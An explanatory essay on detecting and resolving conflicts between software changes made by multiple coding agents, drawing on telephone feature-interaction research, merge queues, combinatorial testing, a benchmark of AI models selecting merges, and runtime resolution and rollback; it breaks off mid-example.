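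With the least detailed specifications, 29 of the detector's 30 warnings concerned classes that went on to fail at least half of their tests. That is a precision of 97%, but warning about every class would have achieved 84%, because 43 of the 51 classes failed. With the most detailed specifications, 18 classes failed. Only 10 of the detector's 23 warnings were correct, and it missed 8 of the failures.

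Some warnings were false because the two halves stored data differently but still worked together. Some failures went undetected because the structures matched but the meanings differed, as when both halves use dictionaries but with different names for the same entry. Such a detector would also miss the mix-up between dollars and cents, since both are numbers. GOLDFINCH, which traces data from one feature to another, could in principle connect the price function to the refund page, but the connection would exist whether or not the units agreed.

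A verified three-way merge goes further by proving that a merged program preserves the effects of both changes. It compares four versions of the program: the original, the version with change A, the version with change B, and the merged one. For any input x, call their results O(x), A(x), B(x) and M(x). A strict definition of a safe merge has three rules:

- If A(x) differs from O(x), then M(x) must equal A(x).
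- If B(x) differs from O(x), then M(x) must equal B(x).
- If neither differs, then M(x) must equal O(x).

The original program and the version with prices in cents have no refund page. The version with the refund page refunds $12 on a $12 order, so the second rule requires the merged program to refund $12 too. The merged program refunds $1,200, so the merge is unsafe. Nobody had to write a property about refunds, because the earlier versions served as the specification. The out-of-date price in Xia and colleagues' opening example breaks the same rule if the inputs include whole sequences of actions.

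Holzmann notes that proving all properties of arbitrary programs is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can always do it. A tool that checks these rules therefore has to limit the programs it accepts, simplify them, or sometimes give no answer.

The rules can also reject a merge that everyone wants. Suppose one change makes the price function include sales tax, and another adds a page that displays prices. The merged page shows prices with tax, as the shop's owner intends. But the second rule rejects the merge because it requires the page to show the same prices as before the tax was added. The tool can't distinguish this from the change from dollars to cents, since in both cases one change alters a function and the other adds code that uses it. The difference is that the owner wants tax on the new page but doesn't want to pay customers a hundred times what they spent.

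### When proofs become cheap

The effort required has always limited the use of formal specifications and proofs. Somebody had to write the properties, maintain dozens of axioms, simplify the code and repeat the proof after each change. AI models can take over more of this work as they become better at writing specifications and proofs. They could, for example, add an axiom for each new way a call can end and check every property again after each merge. A proof checker, a small program that verifies each step, can confirm a proof without relying on the model that wrote it.

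If proofs took little effort to produce, they would be most useful for recording assumptions. Suppose the agent that adds the refund page also formally states its assumption that the price function returns dollars, and proves that refunds are correct if it does. Once the other agent changes the function to return cents, the assumption is false in the merged code, so a checker would reject the merge even if no test calculated a refund.

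But the agent could miss the fault by proving a different property, such as that the refund page pays out exactly the number the price function returns. This is true before the merge, when the function returns 12 and the page pays $12. It is also true afterwards, when the function returns 1,200 and the page pays $1,200, so the proof is correct even though the customer receives far too much money. The agent should have proved that the refund equals the amount the customer paid.

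A related problem is that an agent that derives its specification from existing code can write the code's faults into the specification and then prove that the code satisfies it. Calder warned in 1998 of a large gap between what specifications require of telephone services and what the services do. A proof can close that gap only if the people who want the service supply or check the specification.

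Telephone researchers often had a published standard. When two features conflicted in FIX, the Bellcore documents sometimes specified which should take priority. Most software projects have no such document, and some parts of an AI agent's toolchain, such as its prompts, may have no specification. In the shop example, someone who knows the business has to decide whether a sale applies to contract prices, and an AI model cannot prove the answer from the code.

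Reading a short specification should at least take less time than reading all the code it covers. The owner of the shop could check a sentence such as "the refund equals the amount the customer paid" without knowing how to program. A missing sentence is harder to notice. The winners of the 1998 contest, for example, left out the sentence about what ends a call.

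## How can a long queue of changes be screened?

A project can screen a long queue with quick checks that pick out the changes most likely to clash, then run slower checks only on those. Telephone engineers called this filtering, and large software companies do something similar with their own code. Filtering makes the work manageable, but a quick check finds only the kinds of clash it was designed to find. In a 2026 test of AI models managing queues of related changes, the models merged something unsafe in about 70% of runs.

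### Four billion combinations

Suppose 32 pull requests are waiting to be merged into the same codebase. They form 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs and 4,960 groups of three. Each change can be merged or left out, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible selections. If a full test run takes half an hour, one machine would need 248 hours to test every pair and about 245,000 years to test every selection.

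Even a low conflict rate adds up over that many pairs. If each pair independently had a 1% chance of conflict, a queue would have only a 0.7% chance (about 0.99⁴⁹⁶) of containing no conflicts, and the average queue would contain about five.

Real conflicts are not independent. A change that renames a widely used function may conflict with dozens of others, while a spelling correction on a help page conflicts with almost nothing. In an extreme case, suppose 16% of queues contain one change that conflicts with all 31 others, and the rest have no conflicts. On average, 1% of pairs still conflict, but 84% of queues are now free of conflicts. A project therefore can't use a rate per pair, like those from GitHub, to work out how often a whole queue will be safe to merge. When many conflicts involve the same change, they are also easier to fix, because postponing that change removes them all.

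### Filtering telephone services

From 1995 to 1997, the European project P509, whose partners included Deutsche Telekom and France Telecom, developed a process for handling interactions between services. Engineers would choose which services to analyse, filter out the unlikely combinations, examine the rest in detail, and solve the problems they found. Calder and colleagues later described filtering as the preferred framework among software engineering approaches. Many researchers had accepted that automated methods could only direct a thorough manual analysis.

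A false alarm from a filter wastes some of an engineer's time. A missed interaction is worse, because nobody will look at that combination again, so a good filter errs on the side of false alarms.

P509 did not specify how the filter should work. Kolberg and Magill (2002), in *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, proposed one that needs very little information, since competing companies would not share the details of their services. They describe each service by the connection a caller wants, the connection the service makes instead, and the person the service belongs to. A call from A to B is written (A, B). Call forwarding, which belongs to B, is (A, B) → (A, C). Outgoing call screening, which belongs to A, is (A, B) → (A, announcement). These descriptions ignore timing and the contents of blocklists, so they treat a screening service as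 if it blocked every call.

A program compares two services by trying the users in every role. It catches the earlier case of A, B and C as follows:

1. B's forwarding turns (A, B) into (A, C).
2. The program tries screening with C as the person A is calling, which gives (A, C) → (A, announcement).
3. Forwarding ends with the connection that screening starts from. One service sets up a call that the other blocks, so the program flags the combination.

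The filter has six such rules. One flags any two services that act on the same call for the same person, such as call waiting and call forwarding on busy. Another flags two services that keep passing a call back and forth. The rest mostly concern services that return calls. For example, if A calls B, B's calls are forwarded to C, and C's telephone automatically rings back, A may get a call from a stranger.

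Kolberg and Magill tried the filter on 12 common services, which form 66 pairs. Counting the different roles each user could play, there were 1,026 arrangements to check. The filter flagged 95 of them (9%) almost instantly, and Kolberg and Magill found no interactions among the rest. All 95 showed some questionable behaviour, although users might not mind all of it. For instance, a call to B might be forwarded to C and reach C's voice mail, which could surprise the caller.

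The saving is smaller if we count pairs of services instead of arrangements. Ten of the 12 services act on an incoming call for the person receiving it, so the rule about the same call and the same person applies to all 45 pairs among those ten. Engineers could therefore skip at most 21 of the 66 pairs. The filter helped mainly by showing them which arrangement of callers to examine within each pair.

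The trial is also weak evidence about new services, because Kolberg and Magill tested the filter on services whose interactions were well known. Three of the six rules flagged only combinations that involved automatic ringback or an alarm call service. The filter considers only pairs of services and cannot describe a service such as three-way calling. But adding a new service takes only one more description, and nobody has to edit the old ones.

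### Cheap warning signs in code

A pull request has no one-line description of this kind, so a filter for code needs another warning sign. The simplest is that two changes edit the same file. Xia and colleagues used this sign to find pairs for their experiment on Django, where only 4,262 of the 234,270 possible pairs (1.8%) edited the same source file.

That filter was sensible for building a set of test tasks, but it would be risky for protecting an online shop. In the earlier example, the change from dollars to cents and the new refund page share no file, so the filter would discard the pair that causes the $1,200 refund.

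Uber, the ride-hailing company, built a filter that looks at dependencies instead. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) describes it as part of a larger system for merging changes. Uber's build software divides the code into pieces called targets and records which of them depend on which. A change affects every target it edits and every target that depends on those, directly or indirectly. If two changes affect the same target, they may conflict.

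This method would catch the refund conflict. The first change affects the price function and everything that uses it, including the refund page that the second change adds, so both changes affect that page. Because the refund page isn't in the current code, the filter has to include the dependencies that waiting changes would add. Uber's system does this by combining the dependency records of the current code with those of the code after each change. It seldom needs to, because only 7.9% of changes to the iPhone code over five months altered the dependencies.

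This filter also raises false alarms. If most of a program relies on a few central pieces, a change to one of them appears to conflict with nearly every other change. Uber's iPhone code had long chains of dependencies, so the filter flagged many changes as conflicting that may have worked together.

### Covering every pair in a few tests

Combinatorial testing uses a small set of tests that covers every combination of a few factors. A program with three on/off options has eight possible settings, but *A Combinatorial Approach to Synthetic Data Generation for Machine Learning* shows that four are enough to test every pair of options in every combination. One test turns everything off, and each of the others turns off a different option and leaves the other two on.

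The saving grows quickly with the number of options. For 32 waiting changes, eight builds can cover all 496 pairs:

1. Leave every change out of the first build.
2. Put each change in exactly four of the other seven builds, using a different set of four for each change. There are 35 ways to choose four builds from seven, which is enough for 32 changes.
3. Take any two changes. They share at least one build, because two sets of four cannot fit into seven builds without overlapping. Their sets differ, so each change also appears in a build without the other.

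Each of the seven builds contains about 18 changes, which form about 153 pairs. If each pair independently had a 1% chance of conflicting, a build would have only a 21% chance of containing no conflicts, so most of the builds would fail. A failed build doesn't show which changes were responsible. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) describes larger sets of tests, called locating arrays, that can identify the combination that caused a failure. For a queue with several conflicts, a project might do better to start with smaller groups of changes.

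### Are pairs enough?

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) provides the best-known evidence on how many conditions must hold together to trigger a failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is high and the time is 20 minutes, the number is two.

Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Testing every pair of settings would have found 97% of 109 flaws in recalled medical devices, and the most complicated flaw took four conditions to trigger. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. Tests of every pair did worse on the planning software for a NASA spacecraft, where they found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of others.

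These figures may overstate how many failures testing pairs would catch. Only 109 of 342 medical device recalls had enough detail to count the conditions involved, and simple failures are easier to describe in full. People are also less likely to encounter a failure that needs a rare combination of five conditions, so fewer such failures are recorded in bug databases.

Later results also vary. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page by the American standards agency NIST, recommends covering combinations of four to six factors because testing only pairs misses many failures. But *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports that tests of every pair found 52% of the faults planted in train-control software on average, and tests of every group of four found only 60%. This may be because such software depends on timing, which these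 tests left out.

*Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017) reports a test of all 26,000 or so configurations of JHipster, a program that generates web applications. The test took 80 machines four nights, and 35.7% of the configurations failed. Sampling methods, including one that covered every pair of options, found more faults than testing the 12 configurations the project normally used, but they could exceed a project's testing budget.

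It is unclear how to apply these findings to a queue of changes, because most of the studies counted inputs or settings instead. The out-of-date price in Xia and colleagues' example involves only two changes, but it appears only after a look-up, a bulk price update and another look-up, in that order. A build that contains both changes can therefore pass every test if none of them runs those steps in that order. Kuhn and colleagues warn that combinatorial testing may work less well when failures depend on the order of events.

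Some clashes appear only when three changes are combined. Suppose a database accepts 100 connections and three changes each open 40. Any two need only 80 connections, so all three pairs pass, but together the changes need 120. To catch this, the project has to test the exact set of changes it intends to merge. That final test covers every group of changes within the set, though it catches only the faults its tests can detect. Checking pairs still helps to choose the set and to find the cause when the final test fails.

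### How a merge queue works

A merge queue tests waiting pull requests against the current code and merges those that pass. Without one, a project usually tests each pull request against the code its author started from, which may be hours or days old. For example, before Uber launched a new version of its rider app, developers merged hundreds of changes within minutes, after each had passed its tests. Together, the changes made the app much slower, and engineers spent several hours finding the ones responsible.

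The simplest queue tests changes one at a time, each on top of the last merged change. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues calculate that if there are 1,000 changes a day and each test run takes 30 minutes, the last change would wait over 20 days.

Testing changes in batches is faster than testing them one at a time. *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (2026) cites a study in which batches of two or four reduced the number of test runs by 44–50% for 85% of projects. But one faulty change makes the whole batch fail, and the project then has to split the batch and retest. Large batches fail often, so retesting can take up much of the time that batching saves.

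Uber's system, SubmitQueue, starts later tests before the earlier ones finish. With three changes in the queue, it works roughly like this:

1. The system tests change 1 on the current code.
2. At the same time, it tests changes 1 and 2 together, on the assumption that change 1 will pass. If change 1 fails, the system needs a test of change 2 without it.
3. Change 3 has four possible tests, depending on which of the first two changes get in.

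That makes seven possible tests for three changes, and 2ⁿ − 1 for n changes. A queue of 32 again gives over four billion possible tests, but only 32 of the results will matter. SubmitQueue therefore estimates how likely it is to need each test. Suppose each change has a 90% chance of passing alone, and there is a 5% chance that change 2 passes alone but conflicts with change 1. The probability that SubmitQueue will need the test of all three changes is 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.05), or 76.5%. It will need the test of change 3 alone only if both earlier changes fail, which has a 1% chance. SubmitQueue first runs the tests it is most likely to need, and the dependency filter removes tests that make no difference.

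In one week before SubmitQueue launched, Uber's main iPhone code passed all its checks only 52% of the time. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues report that it had passed them at all times since the launch.

They also measured how often changes really conflicted. Under their definition, which closely resembles the telephone one, there is a conflict when the earlier changes work together and the newest works alone, but the combination fails. When two changes affected the same part of the code, the chance of a real conflict was 5%. With 16 such changes, it was 40%. If the newest change had an independent 5% chance of conflicting with each of the other 15, the figure would have been 54%, so the conflicts may have clustered. These rates, from about 2018, apply only to changes that the filter had already linked.

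Waiting became the main difficulty as Uber grew. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that SubmitQueue abandoned many tests before they finished, and that small changes got stuck behind large ones that might conflict with them. Uber's *Bypassing Large Diffs in SubmitQueue* describes how a small change can overtake a large one if the small change passes its tests both with and without the large one. GitHub and GitLab, two widely used code-hosting services, offer similar queues.

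### Passing tests one at a time

A merge queue guarantees only that the merged code passes the project's tests. It would merge both the change to cents and the refund page if no test caught the wrong refund.

A queue that takes changes in order can also reject more of them than necessary. Suppose change A conflicts with both B and C, but B and C are compatible. If A arrives first, the queue merges A and rejects B and C, although it could have merged both by rejecting A.

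Some changes work only as a group. One might alter the format in which a program saves its files, and another might update the code that reads them. Each fails its tests alone, so a queue that tests them separately rejects both. A person who read both pull requests would see that they belong together. Can an AI model find such groups in a whole queue?

### A queue with hidden relations

*BulkPR-Bench*, which a team at Baidu published in August 2026, tests this. The team wrote 581 small changes for 18 real software projects, in queues of 32 or 33. Some of the changes conflict, in pairs or in larger groups. Others depend on, duplicate or replace each other, work only together, or should never be merged. The largest safe selection from each queue contains between 22 and 27 changes.

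An agent can read the changes and run the project's public tests, but nobody tells it how the changes are related. Depending on the project, the public tests miss between 12% and 42% of the relations. To establish the right answers, the team ran extra tests, hidden from the agent, on every possible selection of changes within each related group.

In the main experiment, the agent sees 32 changes at once and proposes an ordered set to merge. It can hold back up to four changes for later. If the public tests fail, the agent loses every change in the proposal. If they pass, the changes are merged, even when they break a hidden rule.

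The main score covers only the changes that are related to others or should be rejected. For each group of related changes, it is

score = number merged ÷ largest number that could safely be merged

and it falls to zero if the agent merges anything unsafe in that group. In the example of A, B and C, merging B and C scores 1, merging only B scores ½, and merging A with B scores 0. An agent also gets full marks for merging nothing from a group in which nothing is safe. As a result, an agent that rejects the entire queue scores 19%.

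The team also gave each queue a stricter overall score, which is zero if the agent makes even one unsafe merge. Six models each attempted every queue three times, for a total of 324 runs. For comparison, the team ran several simple programs that handle changes in order and rely on the public tests. The best of them retries rejected changes after the code has changed.

| Method | Related changes | Whole queue | Queues completed exactly |
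|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.6% | 5.6% | 3 of 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.0% | 13.0% | 2 of 54 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.9% | 2.0% | 1 of 54 |
| Best sequential program | 53.1% | 0% | 0 of 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 49.4% | 5.3% | 2 of 54 |
| Simple merge queue | 47.8% | 0% | 0 of 18 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 47.2% | 0.1% | 0 of 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% | 0.3% | 0 of 54 |

Three models beat the best sequential program, although GLM-5.2's lead could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger in groups with a relation that the public tests missed, where the best sequential program scored 2.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 32.4%. The program was unlikely to do well in those groups because it had only the test results, while GPT-5.4 could also read the code.

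Only 8 of the 324 runs completed a queue exactly, meaning the agent merged the largest safe number of changes and proposed nothing else. In 226 runs (69.8%), the agent merged something unsafe. In another 59, it merged nothing, which is safe but useless. Only 27 runs (8.3%) produced a selection a project could have used.

These results are more consistent with a score of 66.6% than they seem. Each queue has about ten groups of related changes, and one unsafe merge makes the whole queue unsafe. Even an agent that handled each group safely 90% of the time, independently of the others, would handle all ten safely only 35% of the time.

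### When the model knows the relations

The team then gave each model the true relations among the changes it had seen so far, but still let it choose what to merge and in what order. The models' scores on related changes rose by 22.3 to 50.2 percentage points, reaching 77.5% to 99.1%.

This suggests that the main difficulty is finding the relations. Agents were supposed to list the relations they found, but their lists contained only 35–58% of the relations, with those that mattered most to the result given more weight in the percentage. When an agent had recorded a relation correctly, it respected that relation at least 98% of the time.

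But the list of true relations includes much of the answer. An agent that knows a change must be rejected doesn't have to work out why. A real detection tool would also make mistakes, so the higher scores are an upper estimate of how much one would help.

Seeing more of the queue also seemed to help. All six models scored higher with 32 changes in view than with one at a time, but the gain ranged from 0.1 to 19.1 points. The agents with one change in view could still hold some changes back, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing more of the queue.

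The team deliberately filled the queues with relations and hid some of them from the tests, so the 70% rate of unsafe runs is not an estimate for ordinary projects. The changes were also small, with a median of about 20 lines compared with 49 for real pull requests in the same projects. All the models used the same instructions and tools, so a system built for managing queues might do better, and so might newer models. The scoring also counts every change equally, although a real project might postpone five minor improvements to merge one urgent security fix.

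### Which checks to run first

A project that can't check every pair of changes thoroughly has to decide which pairs to check first. In October 2026, Subramanian and colleagues tested whether the history of two branches helps with that decision. Nearly half of the textual conflicts in their sample involved no file that both agents had edited, so a filter based on the agents' own edits could find at most 53% of the conflicts.

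Their alternative is to check everything that has changed on each branch since the two last shared the same code, whoever made the change. Flagging a pair if both histories include edits to the same file caught 95% of the conflicts in a test set of 497 pairs. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model, found only 2 of the 79 conflicts without a shared file when given just a list of the files each agent had edited.

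The researchers also trained a statistical model to rank pairs by risk, using 12 facts such as each branch's age and how far it had fallen behind. The table shows the share of conflicts a project would find by checking the riskiest pairs first.

| Pairs checked | Conflicts found |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32.5% |
| 20% | 58.1% |
| 33% | 81.2% |
| 50% | 96.6% |

Checking a random third of the pairs would find about a third of the conflicts, so the ranking is a large improvement. It is hardly worth using for textual conflicts, though, because Git, at its median speed, would test all 496 pairs in about 10 seconds. Subramanian and colleagues recommend checking every pair when the check is this fast.

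Ranking could save much more time when each check is slow. If building and testing a pair takes half an hour, checking the riskiest third of 496 pairs would take about 83 hours of computing instead of 248. But the researchers trained and tested their model only on textual conflicts. The change to cents and the refund page merge without a textual conflict, so the model might rank that pair near the bottom.

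A pair with a low score can therefore be checked later, but it should not be treated as safe. When the researchers replaced incomplete branch histories with zeros, as if nothing had happened on those branches, the rankings became noticeably worse. They advise running the full check when a branch history is incomplete.

Software can also use predictions to schedule tasks before the agents start work. Subramanian and colleagues simulated a scheduler that delays a task if it will probably touch the same files as one already under way. In the median project, the scheduler avoided 92% of the overlaps but made the whole set of tasks take 65% longer. Running the tasks one at a time avoided all the overlaps but took 167% longer. The simulation assumed that agents would make the same edits after a delay, whereas a real agent would start from newer code and could adapt to what the others had done.

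## Can conflicts be settled while the system runs?

Software can settle some conflicts while the system runs, as long as it can hold back each feature's effects until it has chosen an acceptable outcome. Telephone researchers built prototypes that did this, but few reached products. Companies can also switch off a faulty website change within minutes, which stops further damage but doesn't unsend an email or recover an excessive refund.

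The methods used before release require a description of each feature, which telephone companies often lacked for competitors' features and for their own old, badly documented software. Calder and colleagues therefore saw runtime methods as the only way to manage interactions in a network with many suppliers. The main drawbacks of runtime methods are that they add processing during calls and must resolve conflicts while a caller waits, without the time an engineer has to rewrite a specification before release.

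### A manager or a negotiation

A resolution is the rule or act that determines what happens in a conflict. In one runtime design, a feature manager sits between the network and the features. It receives each event, such as a call reaching a busy line, and selects which features may respond.

Early managers looked up the answer in tables that engineers had filled in beforehand. One row might bar forwarding from acting while call waiting is handling a call. Such a table needs a row for every pair of features, so it grows quickly. Other researchers ran each feature alone in a test network and recorded its behaviour for the manager to use. This avoids asking a competitor for documents, but somebody has to do it again for every new feature.

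In the other design, a small program represents each feature and negotiates with the others by exchanging proposals and counter-proposals, sometimes through a go-between that suggests solutions from past conflicts. The programs can also use a blackboard, an area of shared data where each one posts what it intends to do and can change what others have posted. In a later version, each program rated possible outcomes from 0 to 100 and adjusted its ratings as the call went on. If a conflict remained, the system chose the outcome with the highest rating.

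Negotiation also depends on advance knowledge, because the programs must be able to tell which goals conflict. Features must communicate too, which was very difficult on the telephone networks of the time. Coding agents can message each other in plain language, but in CooperBench this did little to help pairs of agents succeed.

### Trying the options first

Dave Marples and Evan Magill built a manager that needs no description of the features. It treats any two features that answer the same event as a possible conflict. Reiff-Marganiec (2002), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems*, explains how it works. Each feature runs inside a software wrapper that can copy it and return it to an earlier state. When a second call reaches a busy line with both call waiting and call forwarding, the manager does roughly this:

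1. It sends the event to copies of both features.
2. Call waiting answers with a tone for the subscriber, and forwarding answers with an instruction to send the call elsewhere. The manager holds both answers back.
3. It gives the first answer to the copies, in case it triggers further responses, and records the whole sequence.
4. It rolls back, which means returning the copies to their earlier state, and tries the other answer.
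5. Once it has tried every option, a choice follows. The manager then commits, which means putting the real features into the matching states and sending the chosen messages to the telephones.

The subscriber hears nothing until the last step. If one feature hides the event from another, the manager receives only one answer and can miss the conflict.

According to Calder and colleagues, the manager chose by a simple order of precedence. Reiff-Marganiec's fuller description has a human operator choose when a conflict is new, and a database repeat that choice when it recurs. An operator is too slow for a live call, so Reiff-Marganiec replaced this step with rules, in this order:

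1. Remove duplicate options.
2. Discard any option with a combination of messages that engineers have listed as unacceptable.
3. Keep the options that let the most features act.
4. Of these, keep the ones that include the features with the highest priority.
5. If several are left, take the first, so that the same situation always ends the same way.

The order in which the manager applies the rules matters. In one of Reiff-Marganiec's examples, three features respond when somebody dials a number. Teen Line announces that the PIN is wrong, another feature charges the caller part of the cost, and the last charges the caller nothing. The manager can use one, two or all three responses in any order, which makes 15 sequences. The second rule removes the eight that contain both billing instructions, leaving seven. If the manager applied the third rule first, it would keep only the six sequences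 in which all three features act, and all six contain the contradictory billing instructions.

Reiff-Marganiec tested the rules in a computer model with features from the 2000 contest. Ruling out four kinds of unacceptable combination was enough to resolve every interaction found in 105 two-feature cases. A resolved interaction could still give the subscriber an unwanted result, because the rules let both features act if they technically could. All the features in this test belonged to one subscriber. The manager could not detect conflicts between features at different ends of a call, so it would have missed the earlier case in which A's screening clashes with B's forwarding.

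Speed was another difficulty. The manager took 0.06 seconds to work out the options when four features responded to one event, but 32 seconds when seven did. Discarding bad sequences as soon as they appeared cut the 32 seconds to 19, most of which was spent on an inefficient look-up. Computers are much faster now, but the number of options still grows very quickly as features are added. If each feature gives a single response, three features have 15 possible sequences and ten have nearly ten million.

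### Why few reached products

The clearest commercial example in Calder and colleagues' review is MediaPath, a blackboard-based product from the telephone equipment company Mitel. They also count Touring Machine as industrial, but elsewhere they list it as a testbed, and its developers published no conclusive results.

Calder and colleagues could "only speculate" about why companies made so little use of methods that looked so promising. They suggested that engineers had so far managed to deal with interactions during design, and that changing the network had cost too much. Their review also contains a third possible reason. The methods given the most information about the features in advance made the best choices, but needing that information removes much of their advantage over checking features before release.

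Many runtime methods simply ended the call when they found a conflict. Calder and colleagues thought this might not be a bad resolution. A single call is cheap, and a cleverer answer takes more computing and may still confuse the people on the line. (An emergency call would be an obvious exception.)

### One rule for each contested quantity

*Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions* (Bocovich and Atlee, 2014) proposed that car software have a rule for each quantity that features compete to control, instead of a ranking of the features. Suppose cruise control is set to 120 km/h on a road with a limit of 100. Cruise control sends a request to speed up, while the speed limiter sends one to slow down. The rule for acceleration picks the lowest request, so the car slows down. The rule doesn't depend on which features sent the requests, so engineers can add another feature without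 changing the rule.

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes this approach as always choosing the lowest, and therefore safest, suggested speed. But Bocovich and Atlee's own rule considers the driver's requests first, then those from safety features, then the rest. It takes the lowest acceleration only within the first group that has any requests, so a driver who presses the accelerator overrides the speed limiter.

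Other quantities need other rules. Bocovich and Atlee average the requests for steering and use the most urgent request for the warning chime. If several features request settings for a warning light, the light shows each setting in turn. None of these rules would be a safe default for every quantity. For example, if one feature steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average could steer the car into the obstacle.

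The 24 features in the study controlled eight quantities, and six of these had more than one feature controlling them. Engineers would therefore write six rules, one for each shared quantity, instead of considering 276 pairs of features. However, the researchers tested only whether their notation could express sensible rules. They had developed it using three of the six quantities, so only the other three were a real test. They did not run the rules in a car or simulator.

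Bocovich and Atlee also point out that some quantities are linked, as when brake pressure affects acceleration. Separate rules for the two could conflict. Anti-lock brakes and cruise control could make the car shudder by alternately lowering and raising its acceleration. Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee (2017), in *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions*, extended the method to resolve linked quantities together and avoid sudden changes. They tested it in a driving simulator with 15 features and three quantities, and report smooth results throughout the scenarios.

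A rule of this kind could limit the damage in the online shop that refunds $1,200 on a $12 order. If the code that sends money never refunded more than the customer paid, it would send $12, whichever change was at fault. But if the customer was owed only $3, the faulty page would request $300 and the code would still send $12. Holding any request above the limit until a person has looked at it would be safer. Android phones similarly let the user choose when several apps can open the same video.

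Kästner and colleagues note that such defaults work well because they rely on knowledge of a particular field, which also makes them hard to transfer to other fields. A rule for acceleration doesn't help with refunds. Someone who knows the shop has to decide which quantities need a rule and what a safe value is.

### Asking each feature for less

Most of these methods let one feature override the other. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a way to relax what each feature has to achieve. In its example, turbulence drains the battery of a drone carrying an organ to a hospital. One feature has to deliver the organ on time, and the other has to land the drone when the battery falls below 10%. If the landing feature always overrides the delivery feature, the organ may arrive too late. Lowering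 the threshold to 5% might let the drone finish the delivery, but with a greater risk of running out of power in the air.

The operator sets an original requirement and a minimum for each feature. When two features conflict, software uses a model of the drone and its surroundings to search for the smallest relaxation of their requirements that lets both continue. If they can't both continue without going below a minimum, the software picks one feature's action.

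Chu and colleagues compared this method with fixed priorities in two simulated case studies, each with 25 random scenarios. They measured the margin by which the drone met or missed each original requirement. For example, a drone that must stay above 5 metres but drops to 3 has a margin of −2. In both studies, the average margin across both features was higher with relaxed requirements. In the delivery study it was still negative, meaning that the drone still missed its original requirements on average, but by less than with fixed priorities.

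Relaxing requirements did not guarantee that the minimums were met. In the second study, a drone had to avoid another drone without leaving the map. Its worst margin for staying inside the boundary was −22.3 with relaxed requirements and −46.3 with fixed priorities, both below the minimum. Chu and colleagues therefore recommend fixed priorities for critical functions such as emergency braking.

The method suits requirements that a system can partly meet. In the earlier example of a database that accepts 100 connections, two changes that would each use 60 could run more slowly with 50 each. The method would not help with the refund page, because a price is either in dollars or in cents.

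### Switching a change off

A company that runs a website can often end a conflict by withdrawing one of the changes. A feature flag is a switch in the program that turns a change on or off without a new release. In a staged release, the company turns the change on for a few customers first and then for more if nothing goes wrong. Monitoring software can detect problems such as a jump in failed payments and automatically restore the previous version.

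Suppose the shop makes 1,000 refunds of $12 a day. If every customer has the faulty refund page, one day's overpayments come to $1,188,000. If only 1% of customers have it, the total is about $11,880. The fault doesn't cause a crash, so a crash alarm would never go off, but an alarm on the size of refunds could stop the loss after the first few refunds.

A staged release can also hide an interaction. Suppose a shop with 50,000 customers gives two changes to separately chosen random groups, each with 1% of its customers. Only about one customer in 10,000, or five people, would have both changes. Each change can look safe for weeks, until the shop releases them to more customers and the conflict becomes noticeable. Giving both changes to the same 1% would expose 500 people to the combination, which makes a fault easier to notice while it still affects fairly few customers. The shop could then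 switch off each change in turn to find out whether the fault needs both.

Flags also bring back the problem of having too many combinations to test, which merged code had mostly avoided, because a change behind a flag is optional, like a telephone feature. Thirty independent flags allow over a billion combinations, and a company that leaves old flags in place may be running many that it has never tested.

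Withdrawing a change is also a non-monotonic change, since it can break whatever has come to rely on the original change. If the agents merge the refund page first and the change to cents second, withdrawing the second change fixes the refunds. A month later, other code may depend on prices being in cents, and after the same withdrawal it would read a $12 price as 12 cents. Fixing or removing the refund page would then be safer. Automatic rollback works best soon after a release, before anything else depends on the new version.

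The company could follow a more careful procedure, modelled on Marples and Magill's manager, and try the possible withdrawals on a copy of the site before choosing one. With two changes there are only four combinations to try. The company could replay recorded customer requests on the copy, with payments and emails disabled, and use software to compare the refunds with the amounts customers had paid.

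### What a rollback cannot undo

In Reiff-Marganiec's method, the manager tries out the options, so it must be able to undo everything a feature does during a trial, including changes to shared data. The same requirement applies to AI agents, and some of their actions are much harder to undo than others.

| Action | How to undo it |
|---|---|
| Editing code before release | Restore the earlier version |
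| Releasing code | Restore the earlier version, then repair any data it changed |
| Converting stored data | Convert it back, if the conversion lost nothing |
| Paying a refund | Ask the customer to return the money |
| Sending an email | Impossible, though a correction can follow |
| Publishing a password | Impossible, though a new password limits the harm |

Rejecting an agent's pull request does about as little harm as dropping a call, because the agent can try again within minutes. But stopping an agent halfway through a data migration (the conversion of stored data to a new form) may be worse than letting it finish. For example, if monitoring software stops an agent halfway through converting stored prices from dollars to cents, half the prices will be in each unit, and neither the old nor the new version of the program will read all of them correctly.

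Restoring the old program after the migration has finished also fails, because it would read 1,200 cents as $1,200. The shop also has to convert the prices back, including any added since, which it can do here by dividing by 100. If a migration deletes old addresses, only a backup can restore them, and going back to last night's backup could lose today's orders.

The telephone manager avoided this problem by holding messages back until it had chosen an outcome. A company can delay some agent actions in the same way. Emails can wait in a queue while software checks them, and deleted files can stay recoverable for a month. Large payments can wait for a person's approval. These delays have drawbacks, so they make most sense for actions near the bottom of the table.

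### Two features that keep trying

Some conflicts continue because each side responds sensibly to failure. Zave describes a feature called Call ASAP, which connects two people as soon as both telephones are free. It calls its own subscriber first and then the other person. If any step fails, it waits a short time and starts again. Suppose Alice and Bob both use it to reach each other while Alice is on another call:

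1. Alice hangs up, so both telephones are free.
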